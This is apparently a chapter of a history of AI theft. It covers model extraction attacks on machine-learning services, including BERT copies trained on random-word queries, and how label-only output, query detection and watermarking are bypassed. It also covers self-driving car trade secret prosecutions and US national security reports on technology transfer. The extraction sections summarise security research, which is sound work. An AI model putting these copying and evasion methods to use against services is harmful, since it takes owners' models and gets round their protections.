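BigML's models were decision trees, which sort an input through a series of tests, so the attacker had no equation to solve. But BigML also reported a confidence value with each prediction, and this value often differed from one end point of the tree to the next. Tramèr and colleagues used it to identify which end point an input had reached. They changed one feature of the input at a time and noted where the value changed, which showed them what the tree was testing.

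They also extracted a small neural network with 2,225 weights, using 11,125 queries, or five per weight. Their copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. Even if the method still worked on a model as large as GPT-3, it would need 875 billion queries at that rate, which would cost about $87 million at Amazon's 2016 price.

### Approximate copies of neural networks

For larger networks, researchers mostly gave up solving for the weights and instead trained their own network on the answers. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues did this with services that classify images. Their attacker sends ordinary pictures from a public collection, receives the probability of each category, and trains a new network to give the same probabilities. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-tested the attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the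 original's architecture or training data, or even what its categories mean.

*Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey of such attacks, reports that the re-test covered five complex networks and confirmed that the attack could copy them. The attack worked well even when the copy had a different architecture, provided that both the victim and the attacker had started from networks already trained by someone else.

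Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, found something similar for text. They attacked models that a company might make by taking BERT, whose weights Google had published, and training it further for one task. Their attacker also began with BERT. The queries were either sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia, adapted where the task required it, or random strings of words:

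| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy from Wikipedia text | Copy from random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% |

Surprisingly, nonsense works almost as well as real sentences. This is possible because the attacker's copy starts from BERT, which already contains most of the information about English that the copy needs. When Krishna and colleagues extracted a question-answering model into a small network that did not start from BERT, the copy scored 79.5 out of 100 when trained on real questions and 58.9 when trained on questions made from Wikipedia text. The copy that started from BERT scored 86.1 with the same made-up questions.

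These attacks therefore recovered a company's additions to a free model. They are much weaker evidence that GPT-3 could be copied, because OpenAI had not published the underlying model, and an attacker would have had to train a comparable one first.

### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways a copy can be good. *Accuracy* is how often the copy gives the correct answer, and *fidelity* is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. Someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service needs accuracy, while someone looking for inputs that fool the original needs fidelity, because the copy has to make the same mistakes.

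An attacker who has plenty of unlabelled data can copy a model accurately with few queries. Jagielski and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers from 73,257 labelled photographs, and it was right 97.36% of the time. Their attacker had the same photographs without the labels and used the network to label only 250 of them. A training method that also learns from unlabelled pictures then produced a copy that was right 95.82% of the time.

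The gain was much smaller against a network trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker asked it to label about 130,000 public pictures and trained a copy on the answers. The copy's first five guesses included the correct category 86.2% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a network trained on the pictures' public labels and 97.2% for the original.

Fidelity is harder to achieve. In a test on pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the original's training data and the same random starting weights, but the copies still agreed with the original on at most 93.7% of test pictures. Tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out the calculations were enough to make training produce a different model. On pictures altered to fool the original, agreement fell to 73.6%.

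Attackers could make a better copy by calculating the weights directly, but only for networks with two layers. Each unit in the first layer outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line. If the attacker changes the network's input gradually, the network's output also changes in a straight line, but it bends wherever a unit switches on or off. The change of slope at a bend almost completely reveals that unit's weights. The method needs raw outputs with about 16 significant digits, which a commercial service has little reason to provide.

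Even a perfect extraction may not recover the original weights and constants. If someone doubles all the weights going into one of these units, along with its constant, and halves the weights coming out, the network behaves exactly as before, so the thief can't tell the two versions apart by querying them. They are equally useful to the thief, but the owner can't expect to find its own weights in the copy.

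### Why the defences fell short

The obvious defence is for a service to report only the most likely category, without probabilities. For the simple yes-or-no models, Tramèr and colleagues then needed about 2,050 queries on average with an older method, up from 41. With another method, 827 queries gave a copy that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs. The defence did almost nothing to protect BERT models, and the score of the copied film review model fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%. Rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding them to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked better than using categories alone.

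A service can also look for strange queries. Krishna and colleagues trained a program that recognised their own fake queries about 99% of the time, so that the service could give them random answers. But an attacker can write more natural queries or collect real ones, and an honest customer who sends unusual text may get a useless answer.

*Watermarking* is meant to prove the theft afterwards. The service deliberately gives wrong answers to a tiny share of queries and records them. A copy trained on those answers may memorise the errors. When the service watermarked one query in a thousand, the copy of the sentence-comparison model repeated 53% of the planted errors, compared with 3% for a copy trained on unaltered answers. The owner can check this only if the thief offers the copy to the public, and a thief who expects a watermark can train the copy further to remove it.

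All these defences have to keep the service useful to honest customers, who buy the same kind of answers that an extraction attack uses.

### What companies were worried about

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked 28 organisations how they protected their machine learning systems. The interviewers worked for Microsoft. Each organisation was to name the one attack that would affect it most:

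| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing private data from the model) | 4 |
| Hidden back doors in a model | 4 |
| Finding out whether a person's data was in the training set | 3 |
| Inputs designed to fool the model | 2 |

The answers add up to 29, so at least one count is slightly wrong. Model stealing is still clearly second. A large retailer said it used a proprietary algorithm and would worry if someone could reverse-engineer it.

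Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not have the right tools to secure these systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, apparently by counting three government bodies that did not answer properly. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called such attacks futuristic and said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware. Those priorities were sensible for someone guarding a weights file, because an intruder who gets in through phishing or malware can copy the file without querying the model.

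Kumar and colleagues also asked for a shared catalogue of attacks, modelled on the one the American research organisation MITRE keeps for ordinary hacking. In October 2020 Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) calls it "a first attempt" at collecting the known techniques. The matrix covered both routes to a model because Microsoft had found that attackers combine traditional methods such as phishing with methods specific to machine learning. It did not rank the risks or prescribe firm defences, according to its documentation, *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*.

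### Lost revenue, lost privacy and evasion

Tramèr and colleagues named three harms from model stealing in 2016, and later work largely kept to them. The first is lost revenue, when a customer copies a model to avoid paying for it. The second is lost privacy. In one of their experiments, reconstructing the faces of 40 people from a face recognition model would have taken about 800,000 queries through the service, but extracting the model first and working on the copy took 41,216. The third is evasion, as when a spammer copies a filter and practises on the copy until a message gets through. Based on its experience, Microsoft considered evasion the real purpose of model stealing.

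Practitioners thought about model stealing in similar terms. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), those who considered it relevant mostly mentioned intellectual property, competitors' profits and other business losses. Several who did not said outsiders could not query their models, and three said they replaced the models too often for a copy to be worth much.

None of these harms is a catastrophe, which helps explain why writers on AI risk made little use of the research. Brundage and colleagues mentioned extraction only briefly in 2018, and Critch and Krueger proposed related research in 2020. Risk writers and security researchers did know of each other. Kumar and colleagues, for example, thank Miles Brundage, by then at OpenAI, for discussions. But the secret AGI project in Yudkowsky's memo would not answer outsiders' queries, so nobody could extract its model this way. Risk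 writers would have had more reason to study extraction if they had expected the leading laboratories to sell access to their best models.

Researchers still use the early attacks as standard tests. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, uses Knockoff Nets and the approach of Tramèr and colleagues. Unauthorised *distillation* of a large language model, which means training another model on its answers without the owner's permission, is the same idea on a larger scale. It can copy useful abilities without copying the weights, so guarding the weights file does not prevent it.

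## Trade secret prosecutions: self-driving cars as the first AI theft cases

In 2018 and 2019, US prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing files from the self-driving car projects they worked on, one at Google and two at Apple. Self-driving cars use machine learning to recognise vehicles and pedestrians, so these were among the first prosecutions for theft from an AI project, although the charges were mostly about circuit boards. Security researchers at the time were studying a different kind of theft, in which customers copy a model through its answers.

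### What prosecutors have to prove

A *trade secret* is valuable business information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. It can be a drawing, a program or a list of suppliers, as well as an invention. The federal law on stealing trade secrets is in the *United States Code, Title 18, Part I, Chapter 90* (2016), which Congress enacted in 1996.

All three engineers faced charges under one section of that chapter, *18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets*. Prosecutors have to prove that:

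- the information was a trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it
- the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without authorisation
- he meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically
- he intended to injure the owner, or knew that the theft would.

An attempt is also a crime. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count.

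*Economic espionage*, under section 1831, carries up to 15 years in prison. The thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) explains that prosecutors don't need to show that the thief expected to injure the owner. But they must connect the theft to a foreign state, and taking a job with a private company abroad does not prove that connection.

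The owner can also sue. Before 2016 owners usually had to rely on state law, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act of that year let them sue under federal law. Unlike in a prosecution, the owner only has to show that the theft more likely than not happened, and can ask the court to stop a competitor from using what its new employee brought.

### 14,000 files from Google

Anthony Levandowski was a founding member of Google's self-driving car project and later ran its lidar team. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, which lets a car build a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. Google designed its own lidar, while most of its competitors bought theirs from suppliers. Waymo (2017), which the project became, claimed to have cut the cost of lidar by more than 90%.

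In its complaint against Uber, Waymo said its computer records showed that on 3 December 2015 Levandowski searched for instructions on how to reach the server that held the hardware designs. Eight days later, according to the complaint, he installed the necessary software on a laptop and downloaded about 14,000 files. He then connected a memory card to the laptop for eight hours, and on 18 December he reformatted the laptop, which erased most traces.

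The files totaled 9.7 gigabytes, about three times the size of GPT-2's weights and 1/36 the size of GPT-3's.

Levandowski resigned without notice in January 2016. His new company, Otto, launched in May, and in August Uber bought it for a reported $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving cars. The resignations and the quick sale made Waymo suspicious. It investigated that summer and discovered the download roughly six months or more after it happened.

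Waymo still had no evidence that anyone was using the designs. In December 2016 a parts supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email to its Uber team. The attached drawing showed an Otto circuit board that looked very much like Waymo's own. Waymo then requested public records about Otto from Nevada and learned that Otto had told state officials it had a custom-built lidar with 64 lasers. Waymo sued in February 2017.

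To win, Waymo had to show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, so the complaint also describes its security. Waymo encrypted its networks, required two-factor authentication, and let only employees who needed the designs see them. It had guards and cameras, and it divided orders among suppliers so that none of them knew the whole system. This was more than many of the AI laboratories in earlier sections are known to have done, but it mainly protected against people who had no reason to use the files. Levandowski was entitled to an account on the design server. According to the later indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski* (2019), project employees got one by emailing the administrator.

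### Settlement, sentence and pardon

Uber's lawyers argued that Levandowski had downloaded the files inadvertently when he logged on to the server, Courthouse News reported. Judge William Alsup was not persuaded. In an order quoted by Above the Law, he wrote that Waymo had "compelling evidence" of the download.

The trial began in February 2018, and the companies settled just before its fifth day. Korosec (2018) reported in *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet’s Waymo Unit* that Waymo received 0.34% of Uber, worth about $245 million. Uber also promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software, although the lawsuit had concerned only hardware secrets. Uber's chief executive still denied that the company had received or used any of Waymo's trade secrets.

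In August 2019, after Alsup had recommended a criminal investigation, a grand jury charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft, one for each of 33 files. Of the 26 files from the design server, 25 were designs for circuits, motors and other lidar parts, and one was a simulation of a laser circuit. The seven files from Google Drive were two presentations, four sets of instructions for adjusting or testing lidar, and a weekly planning document.

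In March 2020 Levandowski agreed to plead guilty to one count, and prosecutors agreed to drop the rest. The count concerned the planning document, which listed the technical goals of each team in the project. He admitted taking it to benefit himself and Uber. A rival could learn from it where the whole project stood and what the teams planned to attempt next, whereas the designs would show how one component worked.

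Prosecutors asked for Levandowski to serve 27 months in prison, while the defence asked for no more than a year of home confinement, according to Law360's *USA v. Levandowski*. In August 2020 Judge Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499 in restitution. "This is the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen," Alsup said, as quoted in the Justice Department's statement *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* (2020). He let Levandowski begin the sentence later because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

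Levandowski never served his prison sentence. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, on his last day in office. The White House (2021) quoted Alsup as having called Levandowski a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer that our country needs".

### How much the theft was worth

The plea agreement put the loss from Levandowski's theft at up to $1.5 million, less than a hundredth of the settlement with Uber. The plea figure is an estimate of loss for criminal sentencing, while the settlement is what Uber paid to end a lawsuit that threatened its whole self-driving programme. Neither figure measures how much time the files saved.

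Waymo claimed that the files had saved Uber a lot of time. It said that Uber was more than five years behind in the middle of 2016, and that Otto produced a comparable lidar in only nine months. But Waymo was seeking damages, and the case settled before a jury decided whether the claim was true. Whatever time the files saved, Uber did not win the market, and it sold its self-driving unit to another company in December 2020.

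It would also be hard to separate the value of the files from the value of Levandowski's own knowledge. He had worked on the project for about seven years and would have known a great deal about lidar without taking any documents. Waymo argued that its secrets included what it had learned from "dead-end" designs, which were too complicated or expensive to sell. An engineer can remember those lessons after leaving. When prosecutors announced the indictment, US Attorney David Anderson said that everyone has the right to change jobs, but not "to fill our pockets on the way out the door". Prosecutors can show a jury evidence of a download, but they usually have no such evidence of what an engineer remembers.

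### Two engineers at Apple

Apple would not publicly confirm that its self-driving car project existed. Xiaolang Zhang, a hardware engineer, told Apple on 30 April 2018 that he was resigning to return to China, where his mother was ill. Apple cut off his access and examined his devices and network activity. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018) reports that his network activity had risen sharply in the three days before he resigned, mostly because he was downloading from the project's databases.

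Zhang had taken a job with XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. On 7 July the FBI learned that he had bought a last-minute ticket to China for that day, and agents arrested him at San Jose airport after he had passed through security. The indictment concerned a 25-page document with drawings of a circuit board, but he had allegedly taken much more. *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022) reported that he had transferred 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's computer and that cameras had recorded him removing hardware.

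He first pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea in August 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison, three years of supervised release and $146,984 in restitution, according to NDTV.

Apple caught Jizhong Chen, another hardware engineer, because a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens inside the project's secure workspace on 11 January 2019. Chen had signed a strict confidentiality agreement about six months earlier. Caixin Global (2019) reported prosecutors' claim that he admitted to taking the photographs and to backing up some 2,000 files, including manuals and schematics, on a personal hard drive. It also linked the case to the China Initiative, which the Justice Department had announced two months earlier.

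Chen told Apple he was going to China to visit his sick father, but did not mention that he had applied for a job with a self-driving car company there. Agents arrested him a day before his flight. Apple said disclosing the material would be "enormously damaging", according to the complaint quoted by CNN (2019). Chen pleaded not guilty, and his case was still pending five years later, when the court sentenced Zhang, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets*.

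Both men were leaving or about to leave for China, but prosecutors charged neither with economic espionage. The alleged beneficiaries were companies, and prosecutors did not claim that a government was behind them.

### Source code at Tesla

A civil case involved the AI itself more directly. In March 2019 Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, who had worked on the software for its Autopilot driver assistance system and left for XPeng that January. Tesla accused him of copying the Autopilot source code to his personal iCloud account. Cao admitted uploading code but denied passing any of it to XPeng, which was not a defendant. The case settled in 2021, and Cao paid Tesla an undisclosed sum.

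The code would have shown a competitor how Tesla's engineers approached self-driving, but it did not include the recordings Tesla collected from its customers' cars.

The four cases are similar in most respects:

| Employee | What he took or allegedly took | Where the files went | How the employer noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski (Google) | Hardware designs, instructions, planning document | Personal laptop | Investigation after he and others left for a competitor | Guilty plea, 18 months, pardon |
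| Zhang (Apple) | Circuit board schematics | His wife's computer | Check of his activity after he resigned | Guilty plea, 120 days |
| Chen (Apple) | Manuals, schematics, photographs | Personal hard drive | Colleague saw him taking photographs | Not guilty plea, case pending in 2024 |
| Cao (Tesla, civil case) | Source code | Personal iCloud account | Investigation after he left for a competitor | Settlement in 2021 |

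### Why the charges did not involve weights

None of the criminal charges in these cases concerned trained weights. This is clearest for Levandowski, because his indictment names every file in the charges. It is less certain that the engineers took no weights, since prosecutors charge what they can most easily prove. They charged Levandowski over 33 of some 14,000 files, and Zhang over 25 pages out of 24 gigabytes. Still, Levandowski's main source was a server for hardware designs, which is an unlikely place to keep a neural network.

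Lidar designs were a sensible target for theft in the self-driving car industry. According to the indictment, custom lidar was one of the main things that set Google's project apart from its competitors in 2015 and 2016. Weights trained on one company's sensors would probably also work badly in a car with different ones, so a thief might have needed the hardware designs to use them. A language model takes text as input, so it isn't tied to particular hardware in this way.

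Weights could qualify as a trade secret if their owner guarded them properly. The law is easier to apply to copying the file without permission than to model extraction, because under the 2016 Act reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret. An owner would have to argue that extracting a model in breach of the terms of service is worse than reverse engineering, a question courts had hardly considered in this period.

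Section 1832 is also hard to apply to an employee who posts model weights online out of principle. It requires that the thief intend someone to benefit economically, and the employee could say he only wanted the model to be free. Prosecutors might respond that every company that downloads the model saves money. They could also charge him under other laws, such as computer crime laws.

In January 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. By then, prosecutors were treating files about AI computing as something that could benefit a foreign state.

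### Whom the courts see

All four men were insiders with permission to use the systems they copied from, and three of them attracted attention by leaving for a competitor. Employers noticed these cases and took them to court or to the FBI, so they are not a fair sample of all thefts and do not establish that departing employees are the main threat to an AI project.

Court records can overstate the share of thefts committed by insiders, because insiders are easier to catch than hackers. An employer knows who has resigned and can check what that person downloaded, whereas a hacker may leave no obvious reason to look and may live where US agents can't make an arrest. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that ten engineers steal files when they change jobs, while hackers abroad steal from a hundred companies. If half of the engineers are charged, but only one in a hundred of the hacks leads to charges,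 court records will show five insiders and one hacker, although hackers committed ten times as many thefts.

An insider who stays in the job is also hard to catch. Fuchs kept working at Los Alamos while he passed on the design of the bomb, and no sudden resignation drew suspicion to him. An engineer who copied a few files each week and had no plans to leave would not have triggered any of the events that exposed Levandowski or Zhang.

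Even a company that discovers a theft may keep quiet about it. A lawsuit reveals to investors and customers that the company's security failed, and it requires the company to describe its secrets to a court. Judges can seal documents, but the lawsuit is still embarrassing. The number of prosecutions is therefore a minimum for the number of thefts, and nobody knows how large the gap is.

The cases are better evidence about how an ordinary theft works. They show that a trusted employee can copy gigabytes without triggering an alarm, and that a company with encryption, guards and restricted access may take half a year to discover the theft. Waymo and Apple used logs to reconstruct what had happened, but mostly after the files had been taken.

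### Little use in writing about AI risk

The prosecutions seem to have had little influence on people who wrote about the risks of advanced AI, partly because of timing. Bostrom's analyses, Yudkowsky's memo and the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues all came before the first arrest, although Waymo's lawsuit was already a year old when the report appeared. Zabel and Muehlhauser appealed for security experts in June 2019, after both Apple arrests, but they were worried about sophisticated attacks by states. The 2021 study of AI espionage took its evidence from the Manhattan Project.

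The harms at issue in court were also much smaller than those that risk writers feared. If Uber had used Google's lidar, Waymo would have lost sales and perhaps its place as market leader, and a court could have made Uber pay damages. Yudkowsky was concerned about a theft after which no court would be left to hear the case. But self-driving car projects and AGI projects both employ engineers who can copy files and take another job, and Waymo's experience would have been useful to anyone trying to estimate how quickly an AGI project would notice a theft.

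## US national security reports on the theft of AI research, 2017 to 2021

In the self-driving car cases, a company usually accused one employee of helping a competitor. US defence and intelligence officials added up such losses for the whole country and treated China as the competitor. They also counted many things that no court would call theft, such as a Chinese fund buying a stake in an American start-up or a graduate student returning home after earning a degree.

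### The stolen bomb and the stolen cyberweapon

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan (2017) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* at Harvard's Belfer Center, on behalf of the director of IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence. They looked for lessons in how the government had handled nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyberweapons and biotechnology. They wanted US policy to keep the country's technological lead, support peaceful uses of AI and reduce the risk of catastrophe.

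Allen and Chan warned that thieves might steal and copy military or intelligence AI systems, which would put cyberweapons in the wrong hands. In a recent precedent, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published stolen NSA hacking tools in 2016 and 2017. In May 2017, two months before the study came out, attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment.

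The nuclear and cyber cases lead to opposite expectations about how soon a thief could use stolen AI. The Soviet Union still needed years to build a bomb from the design it stole, while anyone who downloaded the NSA's tool had a working weapon at once. A trained AI system is much closer to the NSA's tool, and in one way worse, because no software fix would stop a thief from running a stolen language model on their own computers. By contrast, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, so the NSA's tool worked only on machines whose owners hadn't installed it.

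### Investors, students and hackers in one list

DIUx, an office the Pentagon had opened in Silicon Valley to work with technology companies, was mainly worried about investors. Its study, *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), found that Chinese investors took part in about 16% of US venture capital deals in 2015, compared with an average of 6% over 2010–2015. An investor can take part in a deal by supplying only a little of the money, so these percentages don't show how much of the companies Chinese investors owned. But Chinese investors were putting money into the same fields as American investors, including AI, robotics and self-driving cars.

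The government had few ways to intervene. CFIUS, a committee of government agencies, could review foreign investments for risks to national security, but only if the foreign investor gained control of the company. It handled about 150 deals a year. An investor could take a minority stake, enter a joint venture or buy the assets of a bankrupt start-up without review. Export controls, the other main tool, mostly covered finished products, and a start-up might have nothing to export yet. Getting other countries to adopt the same control could take up to three years.

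Besides investment, Brown and Singh described eight other ways in which American technology reached China. The channels differ in what they can carry:

| Channel | Example in the study | Legal? | What it is best at transferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber theft | Source code from Google and other companies, disclosed in 2010 | No | Any file, so code, data or weights |
| Insiders | People paid to get jobs at particular US firms | Not if they take secrets | Files and know-how |
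| Investment | Minority stakes in AI start-ups | Usually | Product plans, or a whole company |
| Talent programmes | Thousand Talents, which offers overseas engineers posts in China | Usually | Tacit knowledge |
| Joint research | Huawei's $1 million for AI research at Berkeley | Usually | Methods and early results |
| Open publication | A Chinese database with 26 million foreign journals, patents and reports | Yes | Algorithmic insights |

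The last column is an inference from how AI projects work. Only the first two channels are well suited to taking a private model's weights, and most of the study is about the others.

Brown and Singh said that the illegal channels were the most troublesome. But the list in their summary starts with an estimate that $300 billion of intellectual property is stolen each year, and goes on to include Chinese graduate students and the reading of published papers. A hurried reader could easily conclude that all of this was theft.

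They considered the channels together because China could use several against one company. In cases they described, hackers first found out what a company had and where it kept it, and then the hackers or an insider took it. Another group of hackers altered a company's sales figures so that its managers would value it less and accept a Chinese offer. Their example of Quixey, a Silicon Valley start-up, involved no break-in. Alibaba, a Chinese company that was both an investor in Quixey and an important customer, refused to pay for custom work and then used the resulting shortage of cash to negotiate better terms. If that account is right, Quixey suffered from hard bargaining by a powerful customer, which American start-ups also experience from American companies.

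According to the study, the Defense Department had no agreed list of emerging technologies to protect, and nobody had an overall picture of how fast technology was leaving the country. Without that list, an official could hardly decide whether a company's trained models deserved more protection than its patents or chip designs.

### How the loss figures were made

The $300 billion figure came from a 2013 report by the IP Commission, a private American group. The Commission wrote that annual losses were likely to be comparable to US exports to Asia, which were a little over $300 billion. It did not add up thefts to reach this estimate, which covered theft by anyone, in any industry. The Commission attributed between 50% and 80% of the problem to China, which would make China's share $150 billion to $240 billion.

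A second figure is wrong. Brown and Singh reported that US companies lost $250 billion a year through theft of intellectual property and $114 billion through cybercrime, "totaling $338 billion", but the two add up to $364 billion. They were citing a 2012 speech by General Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, who called the losses the greatest transfer of wealth in history. Alexander put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $114 billion, or $388 billion with lost working time, so the study's total looks like a misprint of that worldwide figure.

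Earlier estimates near $250 billion were poorly supported. The FBI had long put losses to counterfeiting at $200 billion to $250 billion. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked about that estimate in 2010, FBI officials had no record of the data or method behind it.

Other figures in the study sound broader than they were. It repeats a claim that 96% of the world's cyber espionage came from China, but Verizon calculated that figure from cases that it and its partners had collected, which excluded spies nobody had noticed or identified. The study also states that 95% of 165 companies in an FBI survey named China as the culprit. According to the FBI, only about half of the companies reported any theft, and the 95% referred to the cases of those that did. Brown and Singh relied on an article in *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper founded by opponents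 of the Chinese government, for the claim that China's army of hackers had 250,000 to 300,000 soldiers.

In 2017, the IP Commission revised its estimate to between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. Most of this was trade secret theft, which it put at 1% to 3% of an $18 trillion economy. The percentages came from an earlier study that used other illicit activities, such as tax evasion and corruption, as a guide. The wide range shows the uncertainty better than a single number would, but the estimate still depends on the assumption that trade secret theft is comparable to these activities.

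None of these estimates separates AI from aircraft parts or seeds. They also provide little information about what a stolen model would be worth, because in 2017 few companies had a model that was expensive to train and that they wanted to keep private.

### Danzig's doubts about superiority

Danzig (2018), a former Secretary of the Navy, disputed the assumption, shared by most of these writers, that the United States would be safe if it stayed ahead. *Technology roulette* accepted that the American military had good reasons to pursue technological superiority, but argued that superiority does not guarantee security, because complex and opaque technologies such as AI produce accidents, unexpected effects and opportunities for sabotage that can harm even the country in the lead.

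Danzig also thought powerful technologies would spread to people with lower safety standards. His concern is closer than the DIUx study's to the one Zabel and Muehlhauser published the following year, that a careless group might deploy stolen AI. An accident with a copied system could harm the country that first built it, so on his view the United States has an interest in how safely its rivals handle their AI, as well as in staying ahead of them.

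He recommended careful design, planning for accidents, and cooperation with other countries, including rivals. That cooperation requires sharing some information with rivals about how systems fail, whereas the DIUx study was about limiting the information they get.

### A presidential order to share models

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) made American leadership in AI national policy. One of its principles was to protect critical AI technologies from acquisition by "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". "Acquisition", like the list in the DIUx study, covers purchases as well as thefts. The order left the details to an action plan under a separate presidential memorandum, issued the same day, which the White House did not publish.

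The order told federal agencies to review their data and models and look for ways to let outside researchers use more of them, as far as security and privacy allowed. The instruction was sensible, since agencies had little that resembled GPT-2, which OpenAI announced three days later. It also shows that in early 2019 officials thought of a trained model mainly as a resource that too few people could use.

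By June 2026 the emphasis had changed. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) makes protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries" part of US policy on AI, and requires work to harden government and private computer systems.

### Neither legal nor illegal

*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019), a CSET paper, addressed the mixing of theft and legal transfer by adding a third category between legal and illegal transfer. Legal transfer includes buying technology, investing and joint research, while illegal transfer includes hacking, espionage and breach of contract. The third category, *extralegal* transfer, covers practices that the law doesn't clearly forbid and that usually escape supervision, including talent programmes and professional associations with ties to the Chinese government.

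The category is useful because it identifies gaps in the law. A researcher who spends each summer in a Chinese laboratory may be doing nothing wrong, breaking a university's rules on outside jobs, or handing over a company's secrets, and an outsider can't tell which. But the word also casts suspicion on lawful conduct, such as joining an association of Chinese engineers, which most members presumably did to find jobs and friends.

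*Compete, Contest and Collaborate* (Manuel, Singh and Paine, 2019) used two categories, classing the mining of open databases, investment, and the technology sharing that China demands of foreign firms as legal, and cyber theft and industrial espionage as illicit. The agreement among these reports is weaker corroboration than it appears, because to a large extent a few people were repeating and extending one body of research. Singh had also co-written the DIUx study, whose account of talent programmes, open sources and transfer organisations relies heavily on a 2013 book that Hannas co-wrote.

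### What the National Security Commission on AI proposed

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, warns that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

The commissioners doubted that export controls could do much about AI software, because most of it has civilian uses and much of it is public. They preferred to control hardware that few companies can make. They recommended that the United States and its allies restrict sales to China of advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, to keep Chinese chip-making about two generations behind. They also wanted investors from China and Russia to disclose more of their stakes in sensitive technologies to CFIUS. A law passed in August 2018, which the DIUx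 report had supported as a bill, already let CFIUS review some minority investments.

For research, the commissioners proposed:

- an independent body, with government support, to advise universities on research integrity
- help with computer security for research institutions
- action against foreign talent programmes that hide their terms or take intellectual property
- closer vetting of visa applicants with ties to foreign militaries or intelligence services
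- coordination of all this with allies.

Of these, only help with computer security would have directly made it harder to copy a weights file. The commissioners meant that help mainly for universities, but by then companies had the most expensive models.

Model extraction appears in another part of the report, on threats to AI systems. The commissioners listed "model replication" among documented attacks, along with data poisoning and inputs that fool a model. Their list follows security research that Microsoft and MITRE had collected a few months earlier. The concern there is that an adversary will make a military or commercial system unreliable. The commissioners' chapter on protecting technology focuses on controlling chips, investment and researchers, and has no comparable plan for trained weights.

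This was an odd gap in a plan to restrict chip-making, because a shortage of chips makes stolen models more attractive. The commission's report came out nine months after OpenAI began offering GPT-3 as a service while keeping its weights private.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department had chosen prosecution through the China Initiative, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced in November 2018. The initiative was to prioritize trade secret cases, find ways to deal with researchers who passed on technology from universities and laboratories, and teach universities about the danger. Investigators soon turned to scientists who had not disclosed money and posts from China to their employers or funding agencies.

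Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), reporters for *MIT Technology Review*, compiled a database of China Initiative cases because the US Department of Justice would not say exactly which cases belonged to the initiative. They found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases, a quarter of the total, included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers the theft of trade secrets. Another 23 were about research integrity, typically a failure to disclose ties to China. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted when the reporters published their findings.

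The share was low partly because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China. But the charges had also moved away from theft. A professor who hides a Chinese grant from the agency that funds his research can be committing a crime even if he never gives China anything secret. These cases had mixed results. A judge acquitted a Tennessee professor. Prosecutors then convicted a Harvard chemist in December 2021 of lying about his part in Thousand Talents, and a month later they dropped their case against an MIT engineer.

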